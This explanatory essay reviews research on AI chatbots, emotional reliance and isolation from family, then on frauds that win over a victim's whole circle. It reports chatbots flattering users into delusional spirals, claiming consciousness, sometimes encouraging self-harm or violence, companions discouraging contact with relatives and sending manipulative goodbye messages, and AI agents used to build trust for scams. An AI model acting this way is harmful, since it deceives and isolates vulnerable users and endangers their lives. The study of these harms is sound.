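Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. Of these, 10% had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center's chart *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026)). Among adults under 30, about 20% had used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026)).

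A poll described in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found a higher figure, with 27% of American adults who use the internet having had significant emotional or social interactions with AI. Newsday says this included entertainment and relationship advice as well as romantic chats, which probably accounts for much of the gap. A third of these people, or about 9% of online adults, considered the AI a friend.

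None of these figures measures how many people confide mainly in AI, because someone who once asked ChatGPT how to word an apology may count as a user. A South Korean poll comes closer. 김 (2026), in *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, reports that a recruitment site asked 1,110 young job seekers whom they turned to first with a problem. The most common answers were friends (31%), AI (26%) and family (18%). Job seekers on one website are not typical even of young Koreans, and people who turn to AI first may also confide in others.

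Most young people who have an AI companion also have friends. Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) cites a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people worldwide, in which 33% had an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had an AI companion, 26% of the sample would have both, or nearly four in five of those with a companion.

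How close users feel to a chatbot also varies with the type of chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users in a similar study felt less close to the assistant than to any of the people they rated.

### Does it weaken human ties?

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day. After 21 days, they found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, relationships or social health, a measure that includes feeling part of a community. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had helped their relationships more, but they did not score higher on social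 health.

The trial provides little evidence about people who confide in a chatbot, because the researchers asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive. Also, only 155 people finished, 78 of them in the Replika group, so the trial had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was fairly large, nearly half a standard deviation or more.

In a longer trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who had personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who had open-ended ones, but tended to depend on the chatbot less. The heaviest users were lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. De Freitas also points out that the trial had no group that went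 without AI.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. Half stopped for two weeks and the rest for one day, with software blocking more than 30 assistants. The two-week group was 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group after the break, and met people in person more often. Two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey.

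An effect of 0.10 is small, probably too small for the Replika trial to have detected. Participants also knew they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers. The result is still surprising because 84% of them used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks, and only 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked AI. When a daughter asks AI about a broken boiler instead of ringing her father, he has one less chance to notice that she sounds frightened.

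Evidence on people who treat a chatbot as a companion is mostly observational. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of similar people for a year before and after the users first posted in a Replika forum. Replika users' posts came to contain more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also more about other people. A divorce could lead someone both to Replika and to sadder posts, and matching users on their earlier posts can't fully rule that out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained AI companionship with lower well-being through less contact with people.

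AI companions can also relieve loneliness. In an experiment that De Freitas describes, talking to one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, although the benefit did not build up over a week. Another study found that daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. But some users have no one else to talk to, and taking the chatbot away would not change that. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) told an AI companion that she was sad to be venting to it "because it feels like I have no one else".

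The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the findings as mixed, with effects that seem to depend on the user, the chatbot and how people use it. For most people, the average effect over a few weeks is probably small, but a small average can hide rare cases of severe harm. If a chatbot severely harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 78 users would have a 92% chance of including none of them.

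### Rare but severe cases

In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office work. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses his case to introduce delusional spirals, in which long conversations with a chatbot make someone more and more confident of an outlandish belief. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases.

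Chandra and colleagues blame sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users. They simulated a user who starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she gives an opinion and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. A fairly chosen piece has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. She assumes the chatbot chooses fairly, so each misleading piece multiplies the odds she gives the false claim by 1.5. After 12 more misleading pieces than truthful ones, she is 99% sure of the false claim.

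In simulated conversations of 100 rounds, a fair chatbot almost never makes the user 99% sure of the false claim. A chatbot that always backs her latest opinion, inventing evidence if necessary, does so in half of them. Limiting the chatbot to true facts lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still select facts that support her opinion. Warning the user about sycophancy also helps only partly. Torres came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, but the spiral continued.

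The simulation shows that a chatbot can badly mislead someone without anyone planning it, whereas a romance fraudster is working towards a payment. It can't show how often these spirals happen to real people. The simulated user hears only from the chatbot. A relative who brings her evidence the chatbot didn't select could slow or reverse the spiral.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people who had suffered such harm. The chatbots flattered users in more than 70% of their messages and claimed or implied that they were conscious in 21%. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, conversations tended to go on for more than twice as long. That may be because such messages keep people talking or because people who are already absorbed send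 more of them.

The logs contained 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 10%. It responded worse to violent thoughts, discouraging violence in only 17% of cases. The paper puts the rate at which it encouraged violence at 17% in one passage and a third in another. The 19 people took part because something had gone wrong, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use.

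The best evidence on ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The most common severe pattern, a conversation that could seriously distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though such patterns were more common in personal areas such as relationships. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to others, so training a chatbot on these ratings may make the problem worse.

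Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually couldn't see what users did next. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed a belief that grew over months. A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are at risk, since someone who has three conversations a day has more than 1,000 a year.

Newer models produce delusional content less often, but they still do so sometimes. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models by having them write the next reply in 589 conversation histories from people who had experienced delusions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations. That comparison exaggerates the progress because the researchers had picked conversations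 that went badly. A fairer baseline is the 50.3% they found when they reran GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original conversations.

Results varied between companies, and newer or larger models were not always better. Long conversations were riskier. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A safety test that uses only short conversations will therefore underestimate the danger to someone who talks to the same chatbot every night. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

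### Replies that push other people away

Human manipulators often present a target's friends as jealous or unable to understand. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports similar messages from AI companions. The study interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and most of them also shared parts of their chats. When one woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion replied that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if other people did not understand her.

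Another woman's companion objected when she mentioned her real boyfriend, so she began calling him her "boy best friend". While she was visiting him, she got messages on her phone asking why she was with someone else. A third participant told her companion she wanted to end the relationship, and it replied that it would kill itself. She knew it was not a person, but the message scared her.

Many of the companions also sent messages that made users feel needed. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion apps, all of which sent emotionally manipulative messages when people tried to say goodbye, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In a separate test on members of the public, these tactics kept people chatting for longer. De Freitas argues that an app can keep users because they want to care for it as well as because they want comfort. A user who feels guilty about leaving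 her companion alone may cancel dinner with a friend even if she would enjoy the dinner more.

General assistants can do harm in more ordinary ways. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude labelled a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side of the story, and told users what to do about the relationship. In others, it wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Some users later regretted sending messages that did not sound like them. The recipient may also misread such a message, as when a brother thinks his sister has become cold.

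These studies show that chatbots give such replies, but not how often the replies separate people from their families. Chen and Hiniker recruited some of their participants from people who had posted publicly about their AI relationships, and the companion that threatened suicide was playing a mentally ill character from a book. A chatbot may also be right that a relative is abusive. The warning sign is a chatbot that keeps discouraging contact with people when its only information about them comes from the user's complaints.

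### Two deaths in court

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. One concerned Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texan who killed himself that July. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to ignore his family as his depression deepened, and that it encouraged his suicide. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the claims. It also said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support.

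Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. In a lawsuit filed the following March, his father alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini posed as Jonathan's wife, drew him into imaginary missions and told him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. Google replied that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times. The company said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, but that AI models are not perfect.

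These are allegations, and the families and companies have reasons to emphasise different parts of very long conversations. Both sides could be partly right, because a chatbot can give someone a hotline number in one message and draw him further into a delusion in the next. If the claim about the father is true, Gemini gave Gavalas a reason to distrust the person most likely to help him, as the fraudster did with Dr Philipp by accusing the bank's staff.

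### Chatbots that point users towards people

Some AI replies encourage human contact. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she wanted to spend time with other people instead, her AI companion encouraged her to go and added that until then she would always have it. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% in the original conversations. ChatGPT also urges people in distress to contact a loved one or the American crisis line 988, according to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026).

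This could help people who would never have told a relative first. In a study that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped stop them from killing themselves. But none of these studies recorded whether users rang the number or spoke to the loved one. Advice to "talk to someone you trust" also does little for a person who now trusts only the chatbot.

### What a relative can no longer see

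Third parties usually notice a manipulator through something outside the conversation. Jean Booth's friends knew there was a man and could look for him. A bank can question a payment to a new payee. An AI companion may cost no more than an ordinary subscription (one of Chen and Hiniker's participants thought his was worth $40), which a bank has no reason to question. There is also no stranger for a neighbour to see, and nobody whose excuses for cancelling a meeting become less believable over time.

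Proving that the partner is not real won't help either, because the user already knows. One man told Chen and Hiniker that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, yet he was still deeply moved when she said she wished she could cook for him. His family would have to discuss how the relationship affects him rather than whether it is genuine.

A chatbot is also available at every hour, while a fraudster has to sleep or hire someone to cover the night. A man can message it at three in the morning, when his sister probably can't answer. If she persuades him of something over lunch, he can put her arguments to the chatbot before she gets home.

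The company that runs a chatbot holds the whole conversation, which no bank or relative has in a romance fraud, and it can use software to search for signs of danger. But it may also have a financial reason to keep the conversation going. De Freitas notes that companion apps typically make money from engagement. A general assistant may depend less on long emotional conversations, but its maker still wants people to come back. Relatives therefore depend on the company to notice a problem it may have helped cause.

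### How ChatGPT's Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that can alert a friend or relative. An adult user names one other adult in the settings, who has a week to accept. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to reach out to the contact first and suggests how to start the conversation.

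Trained staff then review the case, which OpenAI aims to have done in under an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, by text or in the app. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in and links to advice on how to do so. It contains no quotations or transcripts. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

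The design has three strengths. Users choose the contact while they are well, a person checks the software's assessment, and the warning gives users a chance to speak to the contact first. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her organisation's support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts, had asked for an option like this.

But few people may know about the feature. NPR's reporter and several other users had never received a prompt to set it up, and neither had a colleague who opened a new account. It did not work in voice conversations, and when the colleague asked ChatGPT about it aloud, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If 5% of them had named a contact, OpenAI would still have nobody to alert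 for about 950,000.

People at the greatest risk may be the least willing to name a contact. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others. Unlike a settings page, a therapist can work through that belief with a patient as they choose a contact.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature covers only self-harm. A broker in the United States can call a customer's trusted contact about suspected fraud, but OpenAI's feature would not alert anyone if a woman told ChatGPT that she was about to send her savings to a fiancé she had never met. Nor would it alert anyone if a user stopped taking medication because of a delusion, or cut off his family as Torres did, unless he also talked about harming himself. By then his family might not have heard from him for months.

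### Parental alerts and companion-chatbot laws

OpenAI built Trusted Contact on an earlier system that can alert parents to signs of acute distress on a teenager's linked account. Two of the first laws on companion chatbots took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. The table compares these measures.

| Measure | Who receives a message | What prompts it | Main gaps |
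| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted Contact | One adult chosen by the user | Talk of self-harm that staff consider serious | Fraud, delusion, isolation, users who name nobody |
| Parental alerts in ChatGPT | The parent or guardian of a teenager with a linked account | Signs of acute distress | Adults, and teenagers without a linked account |
| New York law | The user, who gets a referral to crisis services and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm for the referral, time for the reminders | No message to relatives |
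| California law | The user, who gets a referral to crisis services, with reminders to take breaks for users known to be children | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm for the referral, time for the reminders | No message to relatives |

The laws require some protection, whereas one company offers Trusted Contact voluntarily. But most users already know the chatbot is not human, and a reminder of this may do little for someone who believes it has become conscious. Neither law requires companies to look for signs that a user is losing touch with family.

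Companies could extend alerts to fraud and delusion, though these are harder to judge. Someone who writes that her family is against her may be deluded, in danger from them, or drafting a novel. Moore and colleagues had to revise their software several times before it could separate role-play from sincere statements reasonably well. Staff would also often have to judge whether a belief was false. Fraud is probably easier to start with, because a request to pay "taxes" on a frozen trading account is more specific than a strange theory about the universe.

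### Privacy, false alarms and dangerous relatives

People tell chatbots things because they expect no consequences. If they think something they say will lead to an alarmed phone call, some will stop mentioning suicide or move to an app with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's staff also have to review a private situation before they can alert the person's contact, even though the contact never sees the messages.

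OpenAI admits that an alert may not reflect exactly what someone is going through. A mistaken one could frighten a father and embarrass his son, but the father would probably ring, apologise and perhaps have a useful conversation. Someone can die if an alert is missed, so it makes sense to accept some mistaken alerts about self-harm. This reasoning is weaker for alerts about unusual beliefs. A man who receives three calls from his sister about his religious views may remove her as his contact, and then nobody will hear about a real crisis.

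The contact can also be the person harming the user. A controlling husband could insist that his wife name him as her contact, and an alert would tell him that she had discussed self-harm, which he might use to discredit her in a custody dispute. Leaving out the transcript limits what he learns, and the advance warning gives her a little time. But OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether staff can hold back an alert if the conversation suggests that the contact is abusing her.

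Teenagers have less choice, because the alert goes to a parent or guardian. A girl whose stepfather is hurting her may be in more danger if he learns that she has confided in a chatbot. Staff who review the alerts should check whether the conversation mentions harm at home and send such cases to a child-protection service instead.

### What a worried relative can do now

None of the trials tested how relatives can help someone who relies on a chatbot, so the advice here is based on evidence about chatbots and on what has helped with human manipulators. Anyone who hears the person talk about suicide should call a crisis line or the emergency services rather than wait for an alert from a company. It is just as urgent if the person has stopped sleeping, changed their medicines on a chatbot's advice or begun planning to hurt somebody. Someone with a sudden fixed belief also needs a medical assessment.

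A concerned relative or friend can start by asking what the person gets from the chatbot, which may be company after a bereavement or somewhere to complain about work without boring anyone. It also helps to ask what the chatbot tends to say about the people in their life, and whether they ever feel guilty about logging off. A person who laughs and shares last night's conversation is probably fine. There is more reason to worry if they hide the chats, describe relatives in phrases that don't sound like their own, or say that only the chatbot understands them.

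It is better to add human contact first than to delete the app or demand that the person give it up overnight. Replika users in one study expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, though less than losing a pet. Deleting the app secretly would also give the person a good reason to distrust you. Some of Zhao and colleagues' participants turned to other people for ordinary help once they had given up AI. If the person is your brother, for example, you could ask him to fix a shelf with you and to ring you with the dull questions he now types into his phone.

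If a belief worries you, you can offer evidence from outside the person's conversation with the AI. A man who thinks he has discovered a new law of physics could agree to show it to a physicist and decide beforehand what answer would change his mind. He could also open a new chat with the memory switched off, present the idea as someone else's and ask for the strongest objections. The results for longer conversations suggest that the model is less likely to go along with the idea in a new chat. It can still be wrong, and if you have both been asking the same model for advice, its agreement with you is weak evidence that you are right.

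Families and friends can suggest setting up Trusted Contact for one another while everyone is well, and should let the other person choose somebody else if they prefer. Parents can link a teenager's account to their own, but should explain what the alerts do and name another adult the teenager can go to. Families and friends can also ask the person to keep their chat history, because a doctor may need to see how a belief developed.

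Some people will refuse all of this and keep confiding in the chatbot. You can still call them every week and talk about other things. If the model changes or the app closes, they may suddenly lose their closest confidant, and they will need someone who already knows how much it meant to them.

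## When relatives and staff are manipulated as well

Every defence that relies on relatives, friends or staff assumes that at least one person near the target stays outside the deception. A brother who calls every week can help only if the manipulator hasn't won him over too. Sometimes the manipulator wins over one person, like Ann's friend, who stopped objecting when the suitor's flowers arrived, but he can also win over everyone at once.

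### What several protectors are worth

Suppose a target has k contacts, and each would stop the harm with probability p, whatever the others do. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If five contacts each have only a 30% chance of stopping the harm, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%.

A manipulator can lower this figure by winning contacts over. If he has a 50% chance of winning over each contact independently, each one's chance of stopping the harm falls from 30% to 15%, and the combined chance falls to 56%. If he wins over all five half the time and nobody otherwise, the combined chance falls to 42%. He wins over two and a half contacts on average in both cases, but the second does more damage because a single cause, such as a trusted pastor's recommendation, defeats several protectors at once.

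| Who might step in | Chance that someone stops the harm |
| --- | --- |
| Five contacts, none won over | 83% |
| Five contacts, each won over separately half the time | 56% |
| Five contacts, all won over together half the time | 42% |
| Twenty contacts, all won over together half the time | 50% |
| Five contacts, all won over together half the time, plus one outsider | 59% |
| The same six people, but the outsider's chance drops to 10% when the others endorse the deception | 49% |

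These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or how often manipulators win over whole circles. Still, the number of friends a target has is probably a poor guide to her safety. In this example, adding fifteen friends from the same circle raises the chance from 42% to 50%, and adding more can't raise it further. Adding one outsider whom the manipulator can't reach instead raises it to 59%, even if the outsider is no more perceptive than anyone else.

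In the last row, the target's friends endorse the deception. This is worse than their being fooled and saying nothing, because an endorsement gives her a new reason to believe in the scheme. Five friends' recommendations could take her from even odds to 32 to 1 that an investment is genuine, as the suitor's five reassuring signs did. If all five friends are repeating what one man told them, the odds should be only 2 to 1.

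### When the whole congregation invests

Affinity fraud spreads through a group whose members trust one another because they share a faith, a language or some other bond. The North Dakota Securities Department's *Informed Investor Advisory* gives the example of "Jim", who joins a church, spends months getting to know the parishioners and even preaches before he collects any money. Such schemes often pay early investors with later investors' money, so the early investors can truthfully tell friends they were paid. Members who discover the fraud may keep quiet out of embarrassment or try to settle it within the group, which gives the fraudster more time.

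At one church near Seattle, the fraudster was the pastor, whom a worried member might normally have asked for advice. He offered to double or triple people's money within weeks through an overseas trading programme, and 24 members gave him $1.6 million, an average of about $67,000 each. According to Christianity Today, the scheme began in 2003, and law enforcement didn't step in until 2011, when the scheme was collapsing.

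People with much wider experience can fail in the same way. Several famous evangelists, including Benny Hinn, invested in a scheme. Prosecutors later charged its operator with defrauding Christians of more than $160 million. Christianity Today admits that it ran advertisements for a gold-coin dealer who took $5 million from investors. The Christian Science Monitor's *Preying on the Prayful* describes a couple from a Florida ministry who swindled some 20,000 people out of $578 million.

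These cases all reached the authorities or the press, so they can't show how often shared failure happens. They leave out congregations where a sceptical treasurer sent Jim away in his first month. In the Seattle case, investigators who did not belong to the church or depend on its pastor finally acted, but by then the scheme had lasted eight years.

### A country that invested together

In 1996, much of Albania put its savings into pyramid schemes, which pay existing investors with money from new ones. *The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania*, by the International Monetary Fund economist Jarvis (2000), records almost 1.7 million creditors in a country of about 3.5 million people, though someone who used two schemes would count twice. Farmers sold their livestock to invest, and by November one scheme was promising to triple people's money in three months.

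Many of the people who should have warned the public endorsed the schemes. The biggest companies gave money to the ruling party's election campaign. In November 1996 the prime minister and the speaker of parliament accepted medals from VEFA, the largest company, and the president defended such companies as legitimate. Some people invested because they believed the schemes had government support, or that income from illegal activities would keep the payments going.

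From September 1995 to July 1996, the governor of the central bank was "virtually alone" in calling for the authorities to investigate and close the schemes. The governor's job was to decide who could take deposits, and the bank had concluded that these companies were taking them without a licence. But the chief prosecutor said the banking law did not apply to the companies, and the justice ministry refused to give an opinion.

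The IMF and the World Bank were foreign and had no deposits to lose, but they were slow to understand the schemes. They first treated them as part of a useful informal lending market, and gave strong warnings only in August 1996, after an IMF team had seen unusual banking figures and heard the central bank's concerns. When the finance minister warned the public in October, critics accused the IMF of trying to close Albania's most successful firms. The following month, people rushed to invest. According to Tirana Times, The Economist had predicted that depositors "may not take it quietly" when the schemes collapsed. The collapse set off riots and brought down the government, and about 2,000 people died in the violence.

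Albania's investment schemes show what can happen to warnings when officials have joined in. The central bank was independent enough to see the danger, but it had too little support to stop the schemes. The case is a poor model of romance fraud, however, because most depositors had no personal relationship with the operators and the promised returns were attractive in themselves.

### Eleven members of one family

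Thierry Tilly, a Frenchman with convictions for fraud, began working at Ghislaine de Védrines's secretarial school in 1999 and soon befriended her brothers. The Independent's *The guru with a gift for brainwashing* describes how Tilly convinced 11 members of her aristocratic family that an ancient order had chosen them to fight evil. They shut themselves in their château and gave Tilly up to €5 million. He gave most of his orders by phone and email.

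Tilly could control the family from a distance partly because its members controlled one another. Christine, who was married to one of the brothers, eventually lived with the group in Oxford. According to the family's lawyer, quoted in HeraldNet's *‘Guru’ swindler of French aristocrats gets 8 years*, her relatives locked her up for nearly two weeks and deprived her of sleep and food. Ghislaine told reporters at the trial that Tilly had "turned us against one another" (Dawn).

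Ghislaine's husband, Jean Marchand, raised the alarm first. Tilly had tried to recruit him too, but Marchand, a former financial journalist, dismissed his stories as fantasy. In 2001 the family declared Marchand an "agent of evil" and cut him off. He campaigned for eight years while the French authorities held back, although a police investigation had shown that the family's fortune was going to Tilly.

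Robert Pouget, who employed Christine as a cook, got her out. One evening, after she had worked for him for more than a year, she told him that she was supposed to know where a medieval treasure lay but couldn't remember. Pouget said she couldn't remember because she had never known. He arranged for her to call a cousin, who collected her within two days. Her evidence to the police led to Tilly's arrest.

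Pouget had advantages that Marchand lacked. Tilly had not told the family that Pouget was evil, and Pouget saw Christine regularly and wanted nothing from her except her work. Tilly had made this contact possible, because he took 90% of the family's wages and so needed them to have jobs. But other relatives also worked outside the house and stayed loyal to him, so meeting outsiders did not guarantee that someone would leave. The Independent reports that Christine's husband left only after Tilly's arrest, following exit counselling by a psychologist and a lawyer.

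### Fake investors, hijacked friends and false officials

A manipulator can invent new friends for a target or impersonate existing ones instead of winning over the real ones. In Singapore, fraudsters advertise free investment tips and invite people into WhatsApp groups presented as "investment learning communities". One fraudster plays the mentor, and others play satisfied members who vouch for the advice. The Singapore Police Force recorded 2,256 investment scams in the first half of 2026, with losses of S$169.8 million, but did not count those involving these groups separately.

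In another 391 cases, fraudsters contacted people through WhatsApp accounts they had taken over, usually to ask for an emergency loan or help with a bank transfer. The friend who owned the account had not been deceived and might have given good advice, but the target was talking to the fraudster. Victims typically found out when they checked with the real friend, so phoning the friend before paying would have exposed many of these frauds.

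Fraudsters also impersonate the institutions that are supposed to protect people. Singapore recorded 1,363 scams involving fake government officials in the same six months, with average losses of about S$67,000. In 94% of them, the first caller claimed to work for a bank, phone company or other financial firm, then passed the victim to a supposed official. To the victim, this looks like two organisations independently confirming the same problem. Major banks now send customers an app notification when they call, so customers can check that the call is real. Cases fell by 23% from a year earlier, though we can't tell from the figures whether the notifications helped.

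Scammers sometimes target a firm's staff. Emails that appeared to come from suppliers or senior managers led to 262 cases and S$57.3 million in losses, almost three times as much as a year earlier. An accounts clerk who believes her director has approved a payment will also reassure a colleague who questions it.

### What AI could change

Befriending a target's sister takes a fraudster many hours and may bring in no money. If winning over one relative takes 30 hours, winning over five takes 150. AI could hold all five conversations at once for little money, which could make it worthwhile for fraudsters to manipulate a target's relatives too.

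*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI builds trust with one person. For a week, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the AI more.

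The study is good evidence that AI can win a stranger's trust, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a professional fraudster. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they recommended a different app from the one the AI recommended. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Installing an app is also much less risky than sending someone your savings. On the other hand, companies have since built better models than the ones the study used. Nobody in the study tried to win over a participant's friends as well.

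Gressel and colleagues also interviewed people who had worked inside scam compounds. All 34 asked from late 2024 onwards said the compounds used AI every day, mainly to translate and draft messages. None described a romance scam that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers were still cheaper, and bosses left the final request for money to experienced staff. The use of AI in individual frauds is therefore well documented, but its use against a target's whole family is still a forecast.

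*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, work towards a common goal, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. Such agents could fill an investment group with fake members who remember earlier conversations and don't all post the same message. Corrections from ordinary users can help onlookers, but they might get lost among hundreds of false replies.

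Some experiments suggest that people would respond to a crowd of invented people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied mixed groups of people and AI agents that had to agree on a description. Pressure to conform grew with the share of agents. When that share was largest, people were most willing to adopt the agents' wording but least satisfied with the result. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites a study in which people changed their liking for a topic more after watching a robot persuade another agent than after the robot tried to persuade them directly. Staged investment groups also have the target watch others being persuaded. But the paper also cites studies in which adults did not conform to robots, and nobody in any of these experiments stood to lose their savings.

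In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) find no clear evidence that large autonomous swarms are yet running influence campaigns at scale, and expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. Even large numbers of false accounts may achieve little. In Russia's human-run Twitter campaign of 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

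**Copies of people the target knows.** Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they already routinely used brief face-swapped video calls to make an invented partner look real. The same technique could imitate a target's daughter, and a hijacked account would supply old messages to copy her style from. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI-generated content in scams as well documented but says that systematic data on how common it is remain limited.

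A target, her brother and a bank clerk might all ask the same AI model whether a trading site is genuine. Suppose they had each used a different source that catches 80% of frauds, and that the sources err independently. Only 0.8% of frauds would get past all three. If they all switch to one model that catches 90%, each of them gets better advice, but all three miss the same 10%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the general result that a shared tool can look best to each user and still leave the group worse off.

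Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors.

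In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three companies' models to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If n sources have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging them is equivalent to averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent sources. The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent sources. Three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, are equivalent to about 2.1.

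That comparison probably exaggerates how much the models share mistaken beliefs. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because neither knew anything. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on what one expects from independent models and on which questions one asks. Spiro also detected no influence of the models on expert human forecasters, but the test was too small to rule it out. None of these studies tested models on questions about fraud.

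A shared model could also help. A church member whose friends have all invested may have nobody else to ask, and a chatbot could tell her that no honest fund triples money in weeks. In the example above, a shared model that caught more than 99.2% of frauds would do better than the three separate sources. But its answer would depend on what people told it. If the target, her brother and the clerk all repeat the fraudster's explanation, even three unrelated models could make the same mistake. Fraudsters could also fill the web with false reviews for models to find. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network of websites that seems to have been built for models to find, with few human readers and the same articles on hundreds of domains.

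### Protections that might remain

A rule that delays every large payment works even if bank staff, relatives and the target all trust the payee. Singapore's major banks impose cooling periods when customers raise their transfer limits, and since October 2025 they have blocked or held transfers that would drain large sums from accounts with substantial balances. Like other temporary holds, these measures allow more time to intervene but don't change anyone's mind. In Albania, authorities froze the bank deposits of two pyramid schemes in January 1997, which saved the latest depositors about half their money.

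Rules fail when people find a way round them. Albania also limited withdrawals by the other schemes to about $300,000 a day, but the limit applied to each bank account, and VEFA had more than 80 accounts. In principle VEFA could withdraw $24 million a day, which would use up in five days the $120 million it had held in October. Fraudsters in Singapore increasingly have victims hand over cash, gold or luxury watches in person. Rules can also fail because the officials who enforce them are deceived or corrupt.

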